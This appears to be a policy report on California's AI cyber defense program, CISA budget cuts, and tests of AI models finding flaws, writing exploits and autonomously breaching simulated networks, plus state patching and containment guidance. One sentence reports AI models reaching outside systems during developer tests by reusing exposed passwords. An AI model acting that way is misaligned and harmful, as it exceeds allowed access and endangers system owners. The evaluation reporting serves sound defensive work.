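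The request would also cut work that fits the White House's stated core mission. Testing a power company's defenses and advising a water district on how to improve them are direct ways of making infrastructure more secure. The budget fits that mission much better for federal networks than for the utilities that California wants to protect.

Republicans in Congress did not automatically support the request. Andrew Garbarino of New York, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told Nextgov that CISA has a vital role that he continues to "strongly support", and that Congress must make sure it has the resources to succeed. He did not say how much money that would take. Thompson called the cut reckless at a time of tension with Iran and a more aggressive China.

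Former officials and cybersecurity professionals had often said that the earlier cuts went too far, according to Nextgov. Seemant Sehgal, founder of BreachLock, which sells cyber defense services, compared the proposal to cutting a fire department and then wondering why buildings burn. His objection is a little more persuasive than the usual vendor's warning because his company might gain customers from a smaller CISA.

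California objects that states would lose field support, incident response and defensive tools. The program details support the claims about field support and defensive tools, but the evidence on incident response is weaker. The part of CISA that handles threat hunting and vulnerability management would lose $15.2 million, but Nextgov reports that the budget preserves funding for threat hunting and analysis tools. Nextgov also reports that the request would shift more responsibility for some infrastructure security and emergency communications programs to state and local governments. States that take on this work would have to find the staff for it.

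DHS has described the plan differently. Mullin and Edgar (2026) presented the department's case to Garbarino's committee on June 3 in *A Review of the Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. GovCIO Media reported that Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Congress that DHS planned to rebuild parts of CISA. The 137 critical positions fit that promise, but the request would remove 867 positions overall, so DHS would be filling selected jobs in a permanently smaller agency.

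### The estimate of 900 more layoffs

In October 2026, ProPublica published *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026), an investigation of CISA and election security that Government Executive also carried. The article's summary warned that the budget proposal "could necessitate 900 additional layoffs". That number is close to the 867 positions in the request and may be based on them.

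The request would cut 867 funded positions, not 867 employees. CISA had funding for 3,732 positions in 2025, and the request includes 2,865. The agency had only 2,285 employees in March 2026, already 580 fewer than the proposed number of positions.

The comparison is closer in full-time equivalents. The request would fund 2,528, including 183 for the weapons office. The remaining 2,345 are slightly more than the number of people CISA employed in March. On these figures, the request would mostly make the staff losses of the previous two years permanent. CISA could still lay people off, since employees in an office that closes may not qualify for the jobs the agency is adding elsewhere. But 900 layoffs on top of the earlier departures would leave the agency with about 1,400 people, far below what the White House asked Congress to fund.

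That may do little to reassure the states, because if Congress adopts the request, CISA will lose the money it would need to return to its 2024 staffing level.

### MS-ISAC and the grants to states

One of the two other losses the Governor's office cited, the end of federal funding for MS-ISAC, has already happened. The center had served thousands of governments at no direct cost for more than two decades. It has since been moving to paid membership, which is hardest on small governments.

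Cal OES now pays for California's public bodies to join MS-ISAC, so the cost has moved from federal to state taxpayers. This does not fully restore the service California had, because MS-ISAC bases its warnings partly on attacks against its members. If towns in other states leave to save the fee, MS-ISAC will detect fewer attacks, and a California county that is still a member may get some warnings later or not at all.

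Federal money for MS-ISAC has stopped, but Congress restored funding in the 2026 budget for a related service, the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provides alerts and incident help to election offices. The White House wants to end that funding in 2027.

The Governor's office also named the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program as a loss, though it is only a partial one so far. Congress created the program with $1 billion in the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law of 2021. In August 2026 the Governor's office said that the program was nearing the end of its current funding phase, and that Congress had advanced bipartisan legislation to keep it authorized but long-term funding was uncertain.

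Congress can reauthorize a grant program, which lets it legally operate, without appropriating money for it to give out. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) reported in January that the 2026 spending agreement would extend cybersecurity grant programs. But the Congressional Research Service's list of annual FEMA grants has no separate line for the cyber program in either the 2026 budget or the 2027 request. A city that used a grant to buy monitoring software would be unwise to assume that another grant will pay for the renewal.

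The White House also proposed cutting larger grants that the Governor's announcement did not mention. States can spend some general homeland security grants on cyber defense, and Cal OES used this kind of money to start Cal-CSIC. The main state grant program would fall about 29%, from $494 million in 2026 to $351 million in 2027. A similar program for large urban areas would fall by about the same percentage, from $584 million to $416 million. DHS argues that the federal government should not take over responsibilities that belong to others, and that smaller grants will encourage states and cities to pay more themselves.

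The White House requested the same $351 million for the state program in 2026, but Congress raised the program's budget above its previous $468 million. The 2027 request alone is therefore weak evidence that the grants will shrink.

### What Congress has done about 2027

By early December 2026, Congress had not settled CISA's budget for the fiscal year that began on October 1. The House Appropriations Committee had made the most progress, sending its homeland security bill, *H.R. 9310* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), to the full House on June 12.

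The bill would give CISA $2.4 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2025), a June 2026 summary that has the wrong year on its cover. That includes $694 million for cyber operations such as vulnerability management and threat hunting, and $31 million to hire for critical positions, somewhat more than the White House requested. The committee would also redirect $100 million from earlier appropriations to sustain CISA's core work. But it accepted the administration's general argument and described its own reductions as cuts to redundant, unauthorized or duplicative contracts, positions and programs.

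The House figure would bring a second year of cuts. It is about $200 million below the 2026 budget and slightly below the White House request, but it may still be better for cyber defense than the request. The committee's summary does not mention a weapons office within CISA. If the bill leaves that office's work elsewhere, CISA would have about $240 million more for its existing duties than under the White House plan.

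The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own homeland security bill on November 12, but its announcement did not include CISA's amount. The two chambers would still have to agree on one version before it could become law.

A continuing resolution, Public Law 119-103, funds federal agencies through December 11, 2026. Such laws generally hold spending near the previous year's rate, which for CISA would be about $2.6 billion over a full year. The $707 million cut had therefore not taken effect when Newsom announced California's program or in the four months after.

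House leaders then prepared to extend the stopgap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated December 8 and offered by Tom Cole of Oklahoma, would move the deadline to March 19, 2027. It also contains full-year budgets for Congress and for military construction and veterans' programs, but none for DHS. As of December 8, both chambers still had to pass the proposal and the President had to sign it.

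If it becomes law, CISA will go almost half of the fiscal year without knowing its final budget. The requested cut would not reduce its funding during that time, but its staff might still shrink, because an agency that expects to lose 867 positions has little reason to fill vacancies.

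## What AI can do for attackers and defenders, as measured in 2025 and 2026

On April 7, 2026, four days after the White House asked Congress to shrink CISA, the AI company Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for them with almost no human help. Anthropic withheld it from general release. Many of the warnings California officials gave that summer were based on its test results.

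### Mythos Preview and the 181 exploits

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. It counted thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Many were ten or twenty years old. The oldest, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security and is often used in firewalls and routers.

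Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a program that handles video for many online services, for 16 years. Human reviewers and automated testing tools had both missed it. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to exploit it.

Researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test possible flaws, and wrote a report. A second copy of the model then checked whether the flaw was real and important. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

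Finding the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was also cheap. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is the fairer price. That total is less than a fifth of what a California department pays on average for its independent security assessment, though the two serve different purposes.

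The most quoted result comes from a narrower experiment. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the code behind interactive web pages. Anthropic then had Opus 4.6 try to turn those flaws into exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times.

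The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, not different flaws. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox. The target was a test copy of one browser component, without the browser's other defenses, such as the sandbox that normally confines a compromised web page. None of the 181 exploits would have been enough to take over the computer of someone with an up-to-date Firefox. *Defending at the Speed of AI*, a guide for the state's technology chiefs from the California Office of Information Security, cites 181 exploits "against a browser" but leaves out these details.

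The comparison between the two models still holds because both attacked the same weakened target. In a separate case, Mythos Preview combined four flaws into an exploit that did escape a browser's sandbox. Anthropic also regularly tests its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. In that test, Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 gained full control of none.

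Anthropic did not train the model specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, any company that builds a better general-purpose model should expect it to be better at hacking too.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first gave the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. It called this effort Project Glasswing and described it at launch as a step toward "a durable advantage" for defenders. California officials wrote that the state was among those working during this head start, which they expected to be temporary.

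Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the first results on May 22. Most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

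Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By late May, people, mostly at six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating.

That is worse than the April result, when reviewers of 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. The May sample was almost nine times as large, so it is probably the better guide. A false alarm rate of about one in ten is low for this kind of work, but a team that fixed flaws strictly in order of the model's severity ratings would spend some of its time on minor ones.

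Outsiders could check little of this because Anthropic followed the software industry's usual practice of keeping a flaw secret for about 90 days, so that users can install a fix before attackers learn of it. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to having to take the company's word. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, he called the data "fishy" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

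Anthropic's advice partly supports Schneier on the last point. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and that the new model's lead over it was larger in writing exploits than in finding flaws. A state agency could therefore start searching its own code without an invitation to Glasswing.

Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. These include some of the sectors California wants to protect. But the project works best for organizations that can change the software they scan. A water utility that buys its controllers usually has to report a flaw to the manufacturer and wait for a fix.

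### How quickly exploits appear

California's case for urgency depends heavily on the time-to-exploit figures in the Office of Information Security's guide, which are roughly eight months for 2018, about 23 days for 2025 and under one day for 2026. The office names no source beside the figures, and it doesn't explain there which vulnerabilities they cover or whether each is a mean or a median.

The figures presumably leave out flaws that nobody ever exploits, since those have no time-to-exploit to measure. If so, they describe only the flaws that attackers or researchers chose to exploit, and "under one day" does not mean that every newly announced flaw is dangerous by the next morning. Even when a working exploit exists, someone still has to choose a target and use the exploit against it.

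An average can also hide the cases that matter most to a defender. If ten flaws each take 23 days to exploit, a utility that installs patches every two weeks would patch all ten in time. If nine take no time and the tenth takes 230 days, the mean is still 23 days, but the same utility would be exposed to the first nine.

The 2026 figure has another problem if the numbers group flaws by the year they became public. By the middle of 2026, no flaw announced that year had been public for eight months, so flaws that take that long to exploit could not yet be counted. This would make exploitation in 2026 look faster than it will turn out to be.

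The direction of the trend is much more credible than the exact numbers. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview public information about known flaws, and it wrote working exploits without help. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. This shows that an exploit within a day is possible, but not that it is typical.

They also estimated that a skilled researcher used to need days to weeks for each such exploit, far less than eight months. If the state's figure is right, the long delay in 2018 was therefore probably due less to the difficulty of the work than to a shortage of skilled people, who had to choose which flaws were worth their time. AI removes much of that shortage. Flaws that went unexploited because no expert had got around to them are becoming more likely to be exploited, and many of the flaws in a small utility's aging equipment are likely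 to be of this kind.

### Simulated attacks in British tests

The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, has tested whether AI models can carry out an entire attack. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and lets a model attack them without human help.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, a small company | 3 of 10 |
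| April | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | None |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

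The April results come from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The Last Ones test has 32 steps, from exploring a network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimated that human experts would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps across ten attempts, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

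The test network had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not tell from the test whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

Cooling Tower is the most relevant range for water and power because it includes operational technology (OT). Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office computing part of the range, so the failure gave almost no information about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, a newer version of the model solved the range in three of ten attempts, according to the institute's report, quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). No model had solved it before, according to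 the technology news site The Decoder.

California's guide told technology chiefs that this class of tool had "struggled" against a realistic OT range, but there was a newer result by the end of May. The model's three successes in a simulation don't prove that it could stop a real city's pumps, because utilities use many kinds of equipment, some of it decades old, and one range cannot represent them all.

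The institute then spent five months on a harder test, Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network followed many recommended defensive practices. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but the builders planted none in this one, so a model had to find a route the designers did not know about. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the target as an enterprise network, so the test covers office systems more than pumps and valves.

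Two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, solved the Zero Energy range in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 in computing costs. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results as a rapid advance since April. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

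At the median cost, someone could attack a hundred networks of this kind for about $17,000. A human team able to do the same work would cost far more, and few such teams exist. Small organizations have partly relied on not being worth a skilled attacker's time, which offers little protection at these prices.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which are meant to stop ordinary users from hacking with them. No security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a mistake in the setup also gave the models a head start. Thesis9 cautions that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

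The lack of defenders is probably the most important limit of the British tests. An intruder that tries many things over 15 hours gives a monitoring team many chances to notice. Much of Cal-CSIC's work is this kind of monitoring, and the tests don't measure how much it would help. California's guide based its strategy on outside testing in which, it reported, a Mythos-class tool failed to break a well-configured, fully patched environment. The British tests make that result less reassuring, because two models got through Zero Energy, a well-configured network, every time.

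Models have had more mixed results in tests on real products. The security testing firm Irregular measures whether models can find new flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate was 63% on challenges labeled easy, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 14% and 17% at each of those levels. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "elite". The labels are evidently a rough guide to what AI finds difficult, since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, but the results suggest that some targets were still too difficult for both models.

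### Official warnings and real attacks

Intelligence agencies expected these abilities to spread quickly. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an alliance of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies, warned that within months AI could launch attacks that overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, Scripps News).

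The expected wave of attacks did not come for most of the summer and fall. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers released fixes at record rates after June, but officials saw no comparable rise in attacks. AI models did reach outside systems during their developers' security tests that summer, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords.

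On November 3, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne launched the agency's annual review and warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that experts had still not observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The agency also expected AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations with old weaknesses that AI could now find.

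Three weeks later the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, across several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were combining cheap, openly available AI models, or illicitly resold access to commercial ones, with software that security professionals had designed to test their clients' defenses. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

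The two November accounts are compatible. The surge in discoveries is in previously unknown flaws, which attackers don't seem to have used much. None of the weaknesses in the attacks the NCSC had seen were new. AI was helping people find old mistakes, such as a forgotten access key, in minutes instead of years.

This explains the most useful finding for a small utility, that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by good ordinary security practice (NCSC, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, quoted by Martin). The tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later versions might be built for stealth.

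This is only partly reassuring. The NCSC can count only the attacks that it or the victims noticed, and those might not include a quiet intrusion that used a better model. Many utilities also lack ordinary security practices, and advice to do the basics well doesn't give them the staff to do so.

The Zero Energy network followed much of the ordinary advice and was still compromised, probably because the institute tested stronger models than attackers were using in fall 2026. If so, the NCSC's finding describes that season's attacks and will remain true only as long as safeguards keep attackers from using the strongest models. The agency changed its tone in December, after the test, writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

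Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders for now. He argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, because automated defenses are not mature enough to rely on. Mistakes are also more serious for defenders. An attacker whose AI accidentally crashes a target can move on to the next one, but a defender whose AI misreads a signal and disconnects a working pump may leave customers without water.

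### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI can also patch software flaws, and evidence of this predates Mythos Preview. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge that ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA reported that in the final, the systems found 54 of the flaws planted by the organizers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152.

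The systems repaired about four of every five planted flaws they found. The organizers had set up the software so that a machine could test each repair immediately, and nobody had to persuade a busy volunteer to accept it or a customer to install it. Outside the contest, getting repairs accepted and installed was the slow part.

By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of the open-source projects it had scanned. The maintainers had patched 75 of them, about 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and thousands more possible flaws remained unchecked.

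Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the 90-day period for repairs still lay ahead. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Maintainers were also already overloaded with poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

The count later rose, and Anthropic eventually claimed that 421 findings had been fixed, but this was hard to verify. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck reviewed the public ledger and found only 82 entries with an official vulnerability number in the main list and 70 in a separate list that should have matched it. It found no way to arrive at 421. Unannounced fixes may explain some of the difference. VulnCheck suspected that AI had helped write the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough. It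 still considered tools like Claude very valuable for finding flaws.

Organizations that control their own code patched flaws faster. In three weeks, businesses used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software, 28 times the number of serious open-source flaws patched by late May. The comparison is rough because the 2,100 includes flaws of any severity. Anthropic's plausible explanation for the gap is that a company can repair its own program the day it learns of a flaw, while an outsider has to report the flaw to a volunteer and wait.

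A patch protects a system only after it is installed. Web browser updates are nearly automatic, and most users receive them within days. But a water utility may have to find out which of its controllers have the flaw, test the update, schedule a shutdown and send a technician to a pumping station.

The surge in discovered flaws adds to this work. One release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, had over five times the usual number of patches. Microsoft told customers to expect larger batches for some time. Horne reported that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. Each batch makes the software safer for customers who install it promptly, but it also means more work for a small utility with only one technician.

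Customers who are slow to install patches can end up worse off than before. A published patch reveals that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, and AI can help attackers turn that information into an exploit without having to discover the flaw themselves. A utility that needs three months to install the patch is exposed for that time to a flaw that many more people know about. Keeping flaws secret would not solve this, because attackers with similar models could find them anyway. But finding flaws faster mainly benefits organizations that can also fix them quickly.

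Anthropic expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Carlini and colleagues compare AI with fuzzers, automated tools that feed a program random data to make it crash. Some people feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers, but fuzzers became a standard way to make software safer. Developers who use AI to catch flaws before releasing a product will leave attackers fewer to find. Anthropic has an interest in this forecast because it sells AI tools, but the history of fuzzers is a fair precedent.

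The precedent applies best to new software. A utility may keep a pump controller for decades, and 42% of the flaws in the study of American water equipment had no patch. For such equipment, Anthropic's advice to network defenders is more useful than its scanning results. The company recommends tightening default settings, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping thorough logs to help detect intrusions. These measures don't depend on a timely patch, but they require someone at the utility, or someone the state sends, to make the changes and read the logs.

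## California's two defense plans of June and July 2026

In June 2026 the California Office of Information Security and Cal-CSIC issued *Defending at the Speed of AI*, a guide for the people who run technology in state departments. On July 31 Governor Newsom launched Cal-Secure 2.0, the five-year roadmap that the guide accompanies. The AI Cyber Defense Program followed ten days later, as MeriTalk SLG noted. The program's three tasks are finding vulnerabilities, hardening networks and responding to incidents, and the two earlier plans are the best evidence of what those tasks could involve.

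### Twelve areas of work

The guide has twelve areas of work under three themes.

| Theme | Areas |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the foundation | Fix known flaws; harden the edge of the network; divide the network; shorten patch deadlines; list equipment and check suppliers; replace unsupported technology; improve logs; prepare to recover |
| Shift the mindset | Block and contain exploits; use AI for defense |
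| Align people and partners | Make executives accountable for security; share information and defenses with other bodies |

The eight foundation areas come first, and the office admits that "None of them is new". It reasons that a Mythos-class tool succeeds mostly where it finds outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. These weaknesses are common in state government. Maria Lipana, who manages Cal-CSIC's threat intelligence branch, said computers with default passwords are one of the main ways hackers get in, according to Industry Insider.

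AI defense also depends on the basics. AI systems look for signs of intruders in logs, the records that machines keep of logins, connections and errors. If a department never turned on logging for its cloud services, the AI cannot detect a break-in there. The office warns that departments that skip ahead to the later areas will get modern-looking dashboards but weak defenses.

Under the one-year timetable, a department should spend the first 30 days fixing its ten worst known flaws on internet-facing systems, shortening its patch deadlines, starting an equipment inventory, and rehearsing its response to an AI-driven breach with its lawyers and executives. It should also test AI on one type of alert. By day 90 it should have separated its most sensitive systems from the rest of the network, expanded its logs, and required a second proof of identity from every administrator. By day 365 it should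 have replaced its riskiest unsupported technology and made AI a routine part of its defenses.

Part of this order is awkward because the department sets a deadline of hours for exposed systems in the same month that it begins to find out which systems it has. It isn't due to start regular scans for exposed systems until day 90. Equipment inventories stood at only 72% across state departments in June 2024, so some departments would set the deadline without knowing everything it applied to.

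Much of the advice is not specific to California. World Wide Technology, a company that sells technology and consulting services, has a paper with the same title and first eight areas as the guide, and some nearly identical sentences. Vitaliy Panych, the state's chief information security officer when the guide came out, joined the company that summer. It is unclear how the overlap came about. The overlap doesn't make the advice wrong, and most of the foundation work is standard practice. But a department should look harder at recommendations to buy something, since a technology seller would benefit from them.

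### Patching within hours

The office proposes a "workable starting set" of new deadlines. Departments would patch critical flaws on internet-facing systems within hours, critical flaws on internal systems within days, and high-severity flaws within a week.

To patch a system within hours, a department has to prepare well before the flaw appears:

1. It joins software makers' early-disclosure programs, so that it hears about some fixes before the public does.
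2. It keeps a live inventory that can identify every affected machine the same day.
3. It ranks the flaws. A severity score is not enough, because a moderate flaw on a public login page can be more urgent than a severe one on a machine that outsiders can't reach.
4. It tests the patch automatically and uses software to install it on many machines at once.
5. If it can't install the patch in time, a named executive accepts the risk and sets a date to review the decision.

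A simplified, hypothetical example shows why the deadline matters. Suppose a manufacturer announces a flaw and releases the patch on the same day, and a department installs the patch 30 days later. The department is exposed from the day a working exploit exists until it installs the patch. The times to exploit in the table are the office's figures for 2018, 2025 and 2026, with eight months taken as 240 days and "under one day" as one day. The office gives no exact number for "hours" or "days", so the table assumes 12 hours and three days.

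| Time to exploit | Patch after 30 days | Patch after 7 days | Patch after 3 days | Patch after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 days | 0 days exposed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 days | 7 days exposed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 day | 29 days exposed | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Taking 30 days to patch was safe in the first case but leaves the department exposed for almost the whole month in the last. Patching within a week would be enough if exploits took 23 days, so the case for a deadline of hours depends entirely on the 2026 figure, which is the least certain of the three. The deadline is still sensible for exposed systems, because attackers can reach them directly and a department has far fewer of them than internal machines.

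Even with the 12-hour deadline, an exploit that appears after six hours leaves the department exposed for the other six. The deadline doesn't help if attackers find the flaw before the manufacturer does, because no patch exists yet.

Thirty days is a realistic starting point for the example. CSU Bakersfield's *Interim Vulnerability and Patch Management Policy* gives the public university 30 days to fix critical flaws on servers and other high-risk systems, and 60 days on all other systems. If attackers could exploit a flaw after one day, a system patched on day 60 would be exposed for 59 days. The university also allows waivers when testing suggests that a patch would cause problems.

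Oklahoma's state technology agency, OMES, already has a standard that requires work on a critical patch to start within 24 hours of its release and finish within a week. California's proposed deadline for exposed systems is shorter, but it is only advice.

### Dividing the network

Patching leaves intruders fewer ways into a network, and dividing the network (segmentation) limits how far they can go once inside.

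A hacked office laptop can try to connect to almost any other machine on an undivided network. To divide the network, the department blocks all traffic between zones and then allows only the connections that someone has justified. The laptop might still reach the web page where staff process benefit claims, but not the database behind it or the backups.

The office advises departments to start with the systems that would give an intruder the most power. These include the backups, the software that manages large groups of virtual computers, and the identity system, which determines who may log in. An intruder who controls the identity system can create a legitimate-looking account, and one who deletes the backups can demand a larger ransom. Administrators should reach these systems by separate routes that ordinary office computers can't use.

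A department that blocks traffic without preparation will break its own services, because few departments know about all the traffic between their machines. So it should first map the existing traffic. Next, it runs the new rules in a trial mode that records what they would have blocked but lets everything through. After correcting the mistakes, it turns on blocking and gives every exception an owner and an expiry date. Finally, authorized testers start from one office computer and try to reach the protected systems.

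This is probably the most useful of the four mechanisms for old equipment. It works even when a pump controller has a flaw that nobody will patch, because an attacker still needs a way to reach the controller. The guide is not fully consistent on this point. In the patching area, the office tells departments to stop assuming that substitute protections give them more time, but in the area on unsupported technology, it recommends putting machines they cannot replace behind such protections. The two recommendations are compatible if the warning applies only where a patch exists.

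Dividing a network has limits too, because some connections have to stay open for the department to work, and an intruder can use them. Hardening did not stop the AI models in the British Zero Energy tests.

### Containment approved in advance

Stopping an intruder often means disconnecting something people are using. In many organizations this requires a manager's approval, and the manager may be asleep. The office wants departments to make that decision beforehand.

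The department first agrees with each service's managers on how much disruption is acceptable. It then lists specific responses, such as cutting one computer off from the network, blocking traffic from an address, or canceling a user's login. Managers approve these through the same process they use for other technical changes. When a warning is reliable enough, software carries out the response immediately and staff investigate afterward.

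Automatic action is only as reliable as the warning that triggers it. A login at an odd hour might come from an intruder or from an employee working unusual hours. Decoys give much better warnings. A department can create a fake administrator account or a file named to look like a list of passwords, which no employee has any reason to touch. Anyone who uses it is almost certainly an intruder or a snooping colleague. The guide covers decoys under hardening the edge of the network, but they would also make automatic containment safe enough to use.

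The state's current response targets show why officials want to automate. The California Department of Technology's security operations center watches the state government's network and alerts a department when it detects something suspicious. The *Security Event Notification and Response Standard* (2023), also from the Department of Technology, sets a target of one hour for the alerted department to acknowledge a critical alert, two more hours to decide whether the incident is real, and 30 minutes to file a report. If nobody answers, the alert goes up the hierarchy and reaches the state's chief information officer after three hours.

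Deciding and reporting within three and a half hours is fairly fast for people. But GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run through the Zero Energy network took 5 hours 18 minutes, and a department that used its full three and a half hours would have used about two-thirds of the time the model needed.

The target for alerts one level down is seven business hours. If an alert arrives at 4 p.m. on a Friday at an office that works from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., the department can meet the target by filing its report at 2 p.m. on Monday, 70 hours later. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours. A department can act sooner, but an attacker who strikes on a Friday evening expects a slow response.

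The office also wants departments to change what they measure. A department that counts detected attacks can look successful while intruders do serious damage. The guide's main measure for practice attacks is how long defenders take to contain them.

### AI for defenders, and limits on AI agents

AI has three main uses in the guide: sorting alerts, reviewing code and testing defenses.

Sorting alerts, or triage, is the easiest place to start. Security tools produce far more alerts than analysts can read, and most are harmless. For each alert, an AI system can look up the user and the machine, check what else happened at the same time, then dismiss the alert or pass it to an analyst with a summary. The office advises departments to try this on one type of alert and measure the time saved before expanding it.

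In Route Fifty's *Former California CISO reflects on cyber’s importance in state government* (2026), Panych said that AI and automation had cut the time for sorting alerts at the state's own operations center by 98%. He did not give the actual times or say how often the system dismissed a real attack. That error rate matters at least as much as speed, because nobody investigates an alert that the AI has dismissed. He also had reason to present his own center's work favorably. But even a much smaller saving would be valuable to a team that can't hire more analysts.

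For code review, a programmer first asks an AI system to check each change for security flaws. Later the department automates the check, so that new code can't go into use until the AI has examined it. California had started on this by the end of June. The California Governor's Office reported in *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026) that CDT and Cal OES were using two Anthropic products, Claude Security and Claude Code, to scan and patch the state's code. The state's agreement with Anthropic also offered state agencies, cities and counties the company's general assistant at half price, with free training.

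Code review is much less useful to a water district, which writes little or no software.

AI systems test departments' defenses by carrying out practice attacks. A human team might examine a department's defenses for two weeks every other year, while an AI system can keep trying new routes. The office wants each department's most important systems to be under continuous testing within a year.

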